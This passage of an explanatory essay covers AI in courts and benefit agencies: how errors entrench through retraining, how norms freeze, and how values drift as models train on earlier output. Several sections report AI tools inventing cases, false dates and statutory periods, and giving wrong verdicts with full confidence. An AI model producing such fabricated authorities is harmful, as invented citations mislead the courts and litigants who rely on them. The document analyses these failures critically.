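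Unassisted officers make mistakes too, perhaps as many, but theirs are more likely to be scattered, with one officer too strict about illness and another too lenient about travel. A model trained on thousands of such rulings averages out much of this error. Kleinberg and co-authors found evidence of this in their bail data, where a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the decisions themselves did. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that goes the same way every time, so an archive with 40 identical errors can be worse training material than one with 100 unrelated ones.

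Officers who catch 60% of a model's mistakes may still catch enough to keep the errors from becoming entrenched. If a model wrongly refuses 100 claimants and officers correct 60 of those decisions, a retrained model that reproduces the proportions in the archive would wrongly refuse 40 of the next 100 similar claimants. Officers would correct 24 of those refusals, and the following model would wrongly refuse 16 in 100. A model that always drafts the more common result would instead learn the right answer after one round of retraining if officers corrected more than half of its mistakes, but would never learn it if they corrected fewer than half.

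All of this depends on officers checking the drafts against something other than the archive. An officer who doubts a refusal but finds 40 similar signed rulings in the archive has good reason to stop doubting it.

### The career of *Marriage of Twigg*

The problem is easy to follow when a citation is invented, because anyone can check that the case doesn't exist. In the best-documented example, a California couple, Torres and Munoz, separated, and Torres asked a court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reproduces much of the appeal court's account of what followed.

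A friend sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody that described a nonexistent case, *Marriage of Twigg* (1984), as a landmark California Supreme Court decision on the emotional wellbeing of the people involved. Munoz's cousin Bonar, a lawyer representing her for free, cited *Twigg* in a letter, and the citation then appeared in Munoz's sworn declaration. Munoz's opponent, Torres, lost. The court asked his own lawyer to draft the order, as many trial courts do, and she included *Twigg* without checking it. The court approved the order.

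When Torres appealed, Bonar cited *Twigg* again, and his lawyer then pointed out for the first time that the case did not exist. Bonar replied that it was a valid precedent and supplied a false decision date and two more false references. She later admitted that AI tools might have been the source of these details. It is unknown where the Reddit author got *Twigg*, so AI may have embellished the case without having invented it.

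Bonar told the appeal court she had assumed that somebody had already checked the citation because it was in the court's official record, but she and her client had put it there. Mixon (2026), a managing attorney in another district of the California Court of Appeal, calls this "citation laundering" in a commentary of the same name. Each time a citation is repeated in another document, its origin becomes harder to see and the next reader has more reason to trust it.

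The appeal court fined Bonar $5,000 and referred her to the state bar. It also held that a court abuses its discretion if it relies materially on fictional cases, as AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* reports. Torres still lost because his own lawyer had drafted the order, which in the court's view meant he had given up the right to challenge it. The decision that relied on *Twigg* therefore stands, although readers of the published opinion won't be misled by the case.

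### Orders that lawyers write

Georgia has had three similar cases in a year. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial court refused to reopen a divorce. Its order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, relied on two fictitious cases. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025 and told the trial court to hold a new hearing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

In the second, more serious case, a trial court refused Hannah Payne's request for a new trial after a jury had convicted her of murder. The prosecutor later acknowledged using AI to draft the court's order, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order and barred the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. A month later the Court of Appeals criticised another trial court order, written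 by the plaintiffs' lawyer, that ignored binding precedent, misquoted real cases and relied on at least one invented case (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

These orders are AI-assisted rulings even if the judges who signed them never used AI themselves. The December 2025 survey of US federal judges would have missed them because it covered only judges' own use. It also did not include the busy state courts where proposed orders are particularly common.

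In March 2026, the Canadian newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case might cite invented authorities. The defendants are appealing, and they allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*. Nobody has confirmed that AI was the source. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode made the province's courts more anxious to finish their AI guidelines. If the allegation is right, the case differs from the American ones in an important way, because a much larger judgment cites invented decisions of the country's highest court.

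The problem also occurs in arbitration. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* describes an August 2025 award in which a Quebec arbitrator dismissed a claim against the public health agency, citing three non-existent court cases, a non-existent arbitral award and a fake academic article.

### Has a later court relied on an invented case?

There is no documented case of a court relying on an invented authority because another court's judgment had cited it. *Twigg*, an invented authority, came close. A lawyer defended it by saying it was in a court order, but that order was from the same dispute, and the appeal judges asked her for a copy.

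The longest test so far is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the fake cases that lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. The federal judge who sanctioned them attached the text of *Varghese* to the opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, both initially included the full text with live links, some of which led to other fake cases. They replaced the text with an image within a few days. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* well over 250 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, as a warning in a lawyer discipline case.

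That result is reassuring, but *Varghese* was the most notorious fake case, and the opinion that contained it identified it as fake. An invented case in an ordinary custody order has neither that notoriety nor that warning. UNC Law Library notes that the known examples are only those in which somebody got caught and a court wrote about it. In November 2026, Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* ("Case Law Invented by AI"), counted 284 Canadian judgments that noted faulty use of AI, 37 of them from Quebec. The UNC article puts the US total at 1,058 by the start of June. Both figures mostly reflect how often courts noticed the problem, so they can't show how often courts missed it.

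Completely invented cases may be the least dangerous kind of false citation, because a reader who looks one up won't find it. Lexis is adding labels that distinguish them from real cases cited for a fictional quotation or holding. A reader who looks up a real case will find it, and may not read far enough to see that it decided something else. If 20 later rulings repeat the false holding, a reader who does check will have to decide whether the original judgment or the 20 rulings represent the law. Some legal rules probably began this way, through honest misreading, long before computers.

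Both databases now put a warning above opinions that discuss suspect citations and disable the links. This helps people who read the opinion there, but a developer who collects the same opinion from a court's website gets the invented citation without the warning. A language model trained on that text could learn to associate *Varghese* with airline claims, although its training data would also include many articles that call the case a fake.

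### Which mistakes have a way out

Appeal is the most powerful remedy because a higher court can overturn the ruling and explain what was wrong with it. The remedy can also be narrow. In Payne's case, the Georgia Supreme Court sent the matter back for a new order without the false citations, but the result could still be the same. Appeal courts also review only the rulings that somebody challenges. If ten of the 40 wrongly refused claimants appeal and all ten win, 30 wrong refusals remain in force, and the archive still holds all 40 unless somebody removes the overturned ones.

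A judge can act faster by withdrawing the ruling. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in *In re CorMedix* after the defendant pointed out false quotations and other errors. According to Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents, the judge later issued a new opinion that did not mention what had happened. Another federal judge, Wingate, also withdrew an AI-tainted decision. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* reports that both judges said they had removed the originals from the record so that nobody would use them as precedent, and that their usual checks had not taken place before publication. However, removal is hard to complete. Wingate's decision survives as an attachment to a party's filing, and any database that copied either opinion before its withdrawal may still have it. If a new opinion doesn't mention the withdrawal, the database's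 owner also has no reason to look for the old version.

In all these examples, someone could prove the mistake by searching for a case or quotation and not finding it. If a rule's only fault is that it is too strict, a search won't reveal the mistake. The best check is then often a later event, and decisions differ widely in how well later events can test them.

| Decision | Who can challenge it | Later event that tests it |
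|---|---|---|
| Release on bail | the prosecutor | the defendant returns to court or does not |
| Detention before trial | the defendant | none, unless another judge orders release |
| Refusal of a benefit | the claimant, if they can afford to persist | usually none |
| Default judgment | the defendant, if they learn of it in time | usually none |
| Arbitral award | the losing side, on limited grounds | usually none |
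| Ruling of a highest court | nobody, by ordinary appeal | sometimes visible effects on society |

A court gives a default judgment when the defendant never responds. Nobody on the other side reads the plaintiff's citations, so only the court checks them. Such judgments are also a natural place to try automation, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies the idea in collaboration with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A tool could help by catching defects that no opponent will raise, but if it is poorly made, it could let the same defect through in thousands of cases without anyone complaining.

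Benefit refusals have a further bias because of how agencies look for mistakes. An agency that audits its payments will find people it should not be paying, but it will miss Marlow because it no longer pays her. If the developer retrains the model on the audit results, the model learns to correct only the mistakes that favoured claimants. Each new version will then refuse slightly more people, unless the agency also reopens some of its refusals or has officers decide a sample of appeals without the model.

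## How norms freeze

In the invented case of Joan Marlow, the agency still asks for clinic notes even though clinics have moved online and no longer issue them. No legislature or court has changed the "good cause" rule, so the standard will change only if officers start to apply it differently. AI tools fitted to past rulings could make that less likely, but the evidence comes from legal argument and tests of models, and none of it compares a court before and after adopting such a tool.

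### The pull of the usual ruling

A drafting model trained on years of refusals will keep drafting refusals for claimants who have no note unless its training data or input connects video appointments with missing paperwork.

The search tool also reinforces the usual approach. Suppose the archive holds 320 rulings on missing notes, and in 20 of them an officer accepted a phone record instead. The tool shows the ten closest matches. If closeness is unrelated to the outcome, about half of all searches will return none of those 20, and an officer who reads ten refusals may conclude that there is no other way to decide. A tool that ranked rulings by how often others had cited them would make the newer approach even harder to find, because new rulings start with no citations.

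The software also makes it easier to spot an officer who departs from the draft. Before the agency had a model, a lenient ruling was one officer's view among many. Now the software can log every draft an officer changes, and a manager can sort the staff by how often they make changes. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, expects judges to favour an algorithm's recommendation, consciously or not, if they face more criticism for deciding against it.

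### Technological–legal lock-in

Crootof calls the larger problem technological–legal lock-in, an extra barrier to legal change that arises when institutions translate rules and procedures into software. The common law already resists change, but its judges have new experiences, and younger judges replace them when they retire, whereas software changes only if somebody updates it. Crootof thinks that court systems will stay out of date unless the law requires frequent retraining, planned replacement and a budget for both.

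Inertia and lobbying could then make the software as hard to change as a statute. A new government might change its policy while offices still apply the old one through the software. The software can also make it hard to see that anybody made a choice. Crootof compares it to the highways, railway lines and zoning rules that American communities used to reinforce racial segregation after 1948. People later attributed the resulting separation to residents' own choices about where to live.

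The human who signs each decision can override the machine, but is unlikely to do so often enough to correct an outdated norm. Agencies and courts adopt these systems partly to limit human discretion, so they tend to reserve overrides for unusual cases. After a social change, the unfair result is the usual one, and an officer who could make an exception for one claimant without a note would find it hard to do so for 400.

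Crootof supports parts of this argument with evidence. In one experiment, groups of programmers wrote software to enforce New York speed limits. Programs meant to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, compared with 1.5 for programs meant to follow its intent on the same driving. Software can therefore repeat one person's reading of a simple rule many times, but the experiment did not test whether that reading was hard to change. Amazon's recruitment tool, another example, reproduced old decisions by learning from past hiring to penalise women, but Amazon scrapped it, so it is a poor example of lock-in. The central claim, that hybrid systems slow legal change, remains a prediction.

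Some of the argument also applies better to hand-written code than to a current language model. Marlow's agency could add one sentence to its model's instructions to accept phone records, and every office would get drafts under the new rule that afternoon. Teaching 200 officers would take months. Central software may therefore make a change easier once somebody in charge has decided on it. It most hinders changes that nobody orders, in which a few officers try something different, others see that it works, and the standard shifts.

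### The argument from recursive training

Cyphert, Perl and Tu (2024) argue in *AI Cannibalism and the Law* that AI could halt legal change by changing what lawyers write. Lawyers on appeal often ask a court to change the law. If they draft with a model trained on existing law, they may make fewer new arguments, leaving judges fewer to adopt. The article adds that too much training on AI-generated text could leave the law "more static and frozen in one moment in time".

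It predicts a turn towards legal formalism, the view that a case has a correct answer, as a sum does. Legal realists hold that results depend, and should depend, on public policy and current political values.

The claim about lawyers would hold even if humans had written every judgment in the training data, so it does not require a feedback loop. It does depend on how lawyers use the tools. Cyphert and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether AI can be original, but argue that a lawyer who relies on AI too heavily will still be less creative.

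They support the claim about recursive training with a study of image generators and some experiments with language models, in which models got worse when trained on their own output, an effect called model collapse. None of the experiments involved law, and the results don't fit well with the conclusion that law would become static. In the language experiments, later models produced text that the original model would never have produced, so a court that followed them would move away from the old law. In the image study, a steady supply of new human data delayed the damage for much longer, and courts still have such a supply. A static law has better theoretical support in Hardt's calculation that models catch up slowly when their training data keep every old ruling.

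### How models treat precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, and law students had responded much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

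University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported further tests. In one, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors of fact and law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasons in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind them.

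A lower court is supposed to follow precedent, so by the official standard the models did better than the judges. But judges who bend a rule for a sympathetic party leave early signs that the rule has begun to produce bad results, and a model that never bends it does not. If officers had started making excuses for likeable claimants who had no notes, a careful reader of their rulings might have seen the problem coming. The war crimes experiment varied only sympathy and consistency with precedent, so it cannot show whether a model would recognise that the reasons for a precedent had lapsed.

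Other experiments suggest that arguments can substantially sway models. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) describes a study with the computer scientist David Lillis that used real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing quality wrote arguments for each side, and the researchers randomly assigned these advocates to sides. They then ran 24,000 trials with 20 models or set-ups acting as judge. The stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

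A good advocate could therefore move a model away from the usual ruling, at least where human judges had found both sides arguable. Marlow had no advocate, and nobody argued her side to the drafting model before it wrote a refusal. Suttle also mentions Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that a model often reached different conclusions when given the same hard question twice. Such a model is not rigid, but random variation would not help the law follow a change in how clinics work.

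### Models and outdated law

A change in a statute allows a cleaner test because it has a date and a right answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) used India's 2018 reform of specific performance, an order that makes a party carry out a contract instead of paying compensation. Judges used to have discretion to refuse it, but the reform made it the normal remedy, with exceptions. The researchers gave three consumer AI systems 60 contract disputes, ten of them about the reform, and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

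| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 2018 reform, out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct on damages and contract terms, out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Correct overall, out of 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10, out of 60 | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |

John and colleagues suggest a cause they call "precedent overfitting", in which the volume of older judgments outweighs a newer statute, but they say their tests cannot establish it. Their results give it little support, because each system got only one more case wrong on the reform than on damages, a difference that could easily be chance with ten cases in each group. Some of the mistakes also did not come from old law. For example, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for putting right a breach, where the amended Act requires 30 days' notice.

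One answer does look like a frozen rule. Meta AI treated a 2022 Supreme Court decision as settled law, with full confidence, although the court had recalled it in 2024. Meta AI gave a confidence of at least 9 for all 19 of its mistakes. The prompt may have encouraged this confidence by telling each system to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict.

Results from a much larger Chinese dataset suggest the opposite. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old statutes still govern many disputes that began earlier. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 and tested nine models on samples of them. The models had to pick both the right provisions and the right version of the law. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes.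 Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of their errors came from applying the Code to a case that the older law governed.

The models did not favor the old statutes, even though this would be expected if the number of old judgments determined their answers. They could also tell the statutes apart, correctly naming the one a provision came from at least 88% of the time. A hint about when each law applies raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from under 15% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 16% even with a stronger hint.

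A German study, *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), helps to explain the conflict. It tested models with 312 questions on statutes that had changed. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to losing a flat. An email has been enough since January 2025, but before that the objection needed a handwritten signature. Models whose training ended before such changes did badly and tended to apply the old rule. On questions set in the past, newer models often made the reverse mistake and applied current law. Together with the Chinese results, this suggests that a model tends to apply the law that was current when its developers gathered its training data, until it gets newer information.

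Retrieval can supply the law that applied at the time of the events. Prior and colleagues got much better answers when they worked out the date of the events and showed the model only the provisions in force then. Open web search helped less reliably. But retrieval can also bring back the old rule. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports an experiment by Ahmed and co-authors in which outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better when the input stated when the old evidence stopped applying.

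In all these tests, a legislature or a court had announced the change, so they provide little evidence about standards that should change because circumstances have changed. Changing such a standard usually requires somebody to make a new argument. The wording of "good cause" stayed the same when the clinics moved online, so a date filter would find the current regulation but would not remove any of the old refusals.

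### Fewer arguments

Models from different companies tend to produce the same arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, for which invited writers had written 1,039 essays. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument.

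Asking a model to make a set of essays as different as possible helped, but the set still typically covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The second figure matters more for law, because a new legal argument usually starts with one lawyer.

These were opinion essays, and the newspaper probably invited writers partly because they disagreed, but judges are supposed to decide similar cases similarly. A fall from 65% to 3% would be alarming among lawyers seeking to challenge the written-record rule, but much less so among officers who apply it.

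Buying from several developers may preserve less variety than an agency expects. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews studies in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, probably in part because developers train on overlapping collections of web text. Better models may not fix this, since *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. It also describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI ideas made people's stories more creative individually but more similar as a group.

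Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in a Canadian legal magazine, applies such findings to judgments. It raises the concern that judges who start from a model's text become its editors, and that if they all edit text from the same few models, they will stop reaching the law through different lines of reasoning. The column accepts that some standardization of form is useful and that a judge who uses AI to check grammar runs little risk. It objects to judges converging on a model's habits instead of on practices that lawyers and judges have chosen. The research it relies on covers essays and legal memos that models wrote, so it supports the concern but doesn't show that judgments have become more alike.

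### Software that flags a departure

Chinese courts have gone furthest in using past cases to make rulings more uniform. Precedent is not a formal source of law in China, but *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) explains that courts must refer to "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects. Courts also assess lower-court judges partly on how often higher courts amend or reverse their decisions, so those judges have a strong reason to stay close to earlier rulings. Most judges told researchers that past cases play only a marginal role, according to *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), but some rely heavily on the cases a search returns.

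Similar-case search leaves the comparison to the judge, but other tools quantify it. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes how some criminal courts use AI to estimate the "social harm" of an offence from similar past cases, and how judges may use the estimate as a reference point for the sentence. Some courts have also added deviation alerts, which compare a proposed sentence with those in similar cases and warn the judge or a supervisor if the gap is large. None of these studies measures whether the tools have reduced variation in sentences.

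How much the alert slows change would depend on which past sentences it uses for comparison. Suppose sentences for a certain theft have averaged ten months for ten years, and the software flags anything more than two months from the average. Judges come to think that seven months is right, but they avoid alerts, so in the first year they give eight. If the software uses only the previous year, the average is now eight, and they can give seven in the second year. If it uses the whole archive, the average falls only to 9.8, and they cannot give seven without an alert until the eighth year.

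The example assumes that every judge avoids every alert. If a judge could give seven months by writing a paragraph of reasons, the delay might disappear. The alert would then be useful, because it would catch accidental departures from the usual sentence. In a system that assesses judges on reversals, a careful judge may still prefer to give eight months to avoid the risk of being reversed.

### What a fixed rule protects

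There is a good case for making judges' decisions more uniform. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites the well-known but disputed finding that parole boards grant parole less often as a session goes on, then more often again after a meal break. A tool that removed such effects would make the law fairer, and few people would object to losing this kind of variation.

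That argument supports treating today's claimants alike, but not treating them like the claimants of five years ago, when the facts meant something different. *Equality before the Law* (2021) describes consistency as essential to judicial fairness but notes how hard it is to decide whether two cases are similar. A missing note from before the clinics went online may suggest that the claimant never saw a doctor. A missing note from after that suggests nothing, but software that compares files treats the two the same.

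A frozen rule can also be better than the rule that would replace it. If Marlow's agency had a generous standard and came under pressure to cut spending, a model that kept drafting decisions in claimants' favor would protect them until the legislature openly changed the law. Crootof illustrates the general point with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, and with constitutions, which societies deliberately make hard to amend. But identifiable people draft a constitution at a known time, while a model's reading of "good cause" may come from whichever rulings were most numerous when a company trained it.

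Keeping the old standard is therefore not neutral. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) criticise judges who use language models as evidence of what legal words mean, because applying a legal term always involves a value judgement. By the same reasoning, an agency that keeps asking for clinic notes is still making a choice about claimants, even if nobody there remembers deciding to.

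### Could AI speed the law up?

Lock-in concerns how courts decide cases. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) instead considers the number of cases, and predicts that the law will change faster in some areas. Courts change the common law when somebody brings a case, so more trials give them more chances to revise a precedent. AI lowers the cost of a trial by making lawyers more productive. In one study Thompson cites, AI cut the time spent on legal tasks by 12% to 32%.

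Cheaper trials also make settlement less likely. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000, and the claimant expects a 60% chance of winning while the defendant puts that chance at 40%. If a trial costs each of them $3,000, the claimant gains from accepting anything over $3,000 and the defendant gains from paying anything under $7,000, so there is plenty of room for a deal. If a trial costs each of them $800, the claimant wants at least $5,200 and the defendant will pay at most $4,800, so they go to court.

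AI also makes contracts cheaper to write, so they can be more complete and leave less to argue about. For this reason, Thompson makes no firm prediction for contract and property law. In tort law, which covers wrongs such as accidents and defamation, the parties usually have no contract, so only the cheaper trials matter. Courts took decades to adapt liability rules to railways and factories, and Thompson thinks they might adapt to self-driving cars in ten years or less. Benefits appeals resemble tort cases in that Marlow could not have negotiated the meaning of "good cause" in advance.

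Thompson offers a theory but no data on legal change. He says the theory could fail if overloaded courts raise fees or narrow the rules on who can sue. Fast change can also make the rules hard to predict, which may lead investors to hold back.

The theory depends on judges sometimes being willing to depart from precedent. If lawyers' models produce the same few arguments and judges' tools return the usual authorities, most of the rulings from three times as many trials could confirm the old rule. Lee, Kim and colleagues studied two centuries of US opinions and found that a larger stock of cases did not lead to bolder rulings, which gives some reason for doubt.

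### Measuring the pace of change

Crootof and Thompson could both be right, because they describe different quantities. Suppose litigants challenge 1,000 precedents a year and courts overrule 20 of them. After AI makes litigation cheaper, litigants challenge 3,000 a year and courts overrule 30. The law then changes 50% faster, which would support Thompson, but each challenge is half as likely to succeed, which would support Crootof. Researchers therefore need both the number of overrulings and the success rate. They would also need to check whether the extra challenges were weaker, since that would lower the success rate without any lock-in.

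Two other measures could show whether the law is narrowing. In a comment on the Slaw column, the reader Steph Swierenga proposes tracking the diversity of citations and the similarity of decisions, with the years before AI drafting as a baseline. One way to measure citation diversity is to square each authority's share of all citations, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If rulings on missed reviews cite four cases equally often, the result is 4. If one case gets 85% of the citations and the other three get 5% each, the result is about 1.4.

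Neither measure is proof by itself. Citations also concentrate when a high court settles a question well, and two opinions can look alike because their court uses a template for headings. A fairer test would compare courts that adopted the same tool at different times and score the legal reasoning separately from the standard passages.

The most direct way to measure a frozen norm is to time how long offices take to change their rulings after a change with a known date. If clinics stopped issuing notes in a particular month, researchers could measure how long each office took to accept other evidence in half of its rulings on missing notes. If an agency introduced its drafting model in some offices first, researchers could compare the delays in offices with and without the model.

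## How values shift over successive models

Value drift is a shift in values that nobody chose. Unlike a frozen norm, it does not require circumstances to change, and unlike an entrenched error, it does not require any single ruling to be wrong. Competent officers can disagree about whether a sick child is good cause for missing a medical review. An agency could therefore go from allowing 60% of these appeals to allowing 40%, and each refusal could look defensible on its own.

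Nobody has measured this kind of drift in a court. The evidence comes from mathematics, experiments in which models learn from other models' output, and records of chatbot conversations.

### A small bias at every retraining

Suppose competent officers would always refuse 40% of sick-child appeals, and the agency's first model also refuses 40%. But the developer's cleaning filter removes very short documents, and rulings that grant an appeal tend to be shorter, so each new model is slightly stricter than the rulings officers signed. Call this bias *b*, in percentage points, and let *s*ₜ be the distance between the current model's refusal rate and 40%.

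A share λ of the rulings follow the model and the rest follow the officers' own view, so the refusal rate in the rulings shifts by λ*s*ₜ. The next model learns that shift and adds the bias again:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = λ*s*ₜ + *b*

Starting from zero, the shift is *b*, then *b* + λ*b*, then *b* + λ*b* + λ²*b*. Each new term is smaller than the last if λ is below 1, and the sum approaches

*b*/(1 − λ)

The table shows the model's shift, in percentage points, if *b* is one point.

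| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 retraining | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After 3 retrainings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| After 10 retrainings | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Eventually | 5 | 20 | no limit |

Without new human decisions, the formula sets no limit on the shift, which in practice would continue until the model refused everyone. The one-point bias is only an illustration.

At λ = 0.95, an auditor who compared each model only with its predecessor could approve ten changes of at most one point each and miss a total shift of eight points.

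Keeping old rulings in the training data slows the shift here, although it delayed the correction of an outdated standard. If the agency trains on all its rulings and starts with an archive the size of one round, the shift at λ = 0.8 is 2.1 points after ten retrainings instead of 4.5. The shift still approaches 5 points in the long run, because the bias returns with each retraining and the archive slowly fills with rulings that carry it.

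### Drift by chance

Values can also drift without any consistent bias. Suppose every ruling follows the model, the model grants 60% of appeals, and the agency decides 1,000 a year. Each draft depends partly on chance, so the year's total might be 585 or 615 grants instead of 600. The next model learns the new proportion, and its results vary around that. The rate typically changes by about 1.5 points a year, and after 25 years it is typically nearly 8 points from where it began. If officers decide a fifth of the appeals afresh, their decisions keep pulling the rate back, and the typical distance levels off at about 2.6 points.

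Researchers found a similar effect in early work on model collapse, the damage that builds up when models learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, repeatedly fitted a bell curve to a sample and drew the next sample from that curve. They proved that the curve becomes ever narrower and, on average, ends up arbitrarily far from the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders at random, not because the curve narrows.

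If an agency can only grant or refuse appeals, the same theory predicts that a closed loop will end with every appeal decided the same way. If the first model grants 60% of appeals, there is a 60% chance that the last one grants everything and a 40% chance that it refuses everything. But with 1,000 appeals a round, reaching that point would take more than a thousand retrainings on average, so a bias of one percentage point is a much more urgent problem than chance.

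### How rare cases disappear

Rare reasons for granting an appeal tend to disappear by chance much sooner than common ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's rulings excuses a claimant because a flood had closed every clinic in the district. If the model drafts 1,000 rulings and the next model learns only from those, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the flood exception. In that case, neither the next model nor its successors have an example of it.

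Shumailov and colleagues (first circulated in 2023, published in *Nature* in 2024) call the loss of rare cases "early model collapse". In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. In their language experiment, they trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that. Performance fell, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round.

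Later researchers questioned whether developers would ever throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

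They also proved why this happens in a simpler statistical model. If new data replace old, each generation adds a similar amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error each generation adds shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

A model can lose rare cases even if its average error stays bounded. In a test with pictures of faces, the models that kept all their data still generated both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. The flood exception could disappear in the same way, and an agency that measured only its overall accuracy would hardly notice.

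Other results on mixed data are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone. Both findings are compatible with a bounded error, because a bounded error can still be large. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Schaeffer's group considers the catastrophic forms of collapse unrealistic but takes the loss of rare data seriously, partly because it can harm disadvantaged groups most. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites a similar argument that marginalised communities may be affected earlier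 and more severely.

Counting rare cases may not be enough to protect them. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, adding random noise to the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the new images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the "bag" category and made the real bags less typical. An agency could have the same problem with a category such as "family emergency". The category might stay at 5% of successful appeals while cases about missed trains and family weddings replace those about sick children.

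Courts have a protection that these experiments lack, because floods happen regardless of what a model drafts and new claimants will keep bringing cases with the same facts. The agency can still lose the exception that excuses those claimants. If officers decide a fifth of the 1,000 appeals in each round without the model, they will see a flood case about once every five rounds and can excuse the claimant again.

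An agency's exposure to drift also depends on where its supplier gets data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced the data had only stable sources, but it collapses if unstable data reach it through any chain of other models. Even an agency with careful officers could therefore import drift if its supplier trained the model on another agency's unchecked drafts.

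### When the learner's assumptions take over

Retraining can also push decisions toward a model's built-in assumptions. Cognitive scientists study this as iterated learning, in which each person learns from examples the previous learner produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who combine evidence with a prior, meaning their beliefs before they see it. If all the learners share a prior, the chain converges to it, whatever the first learner knew.

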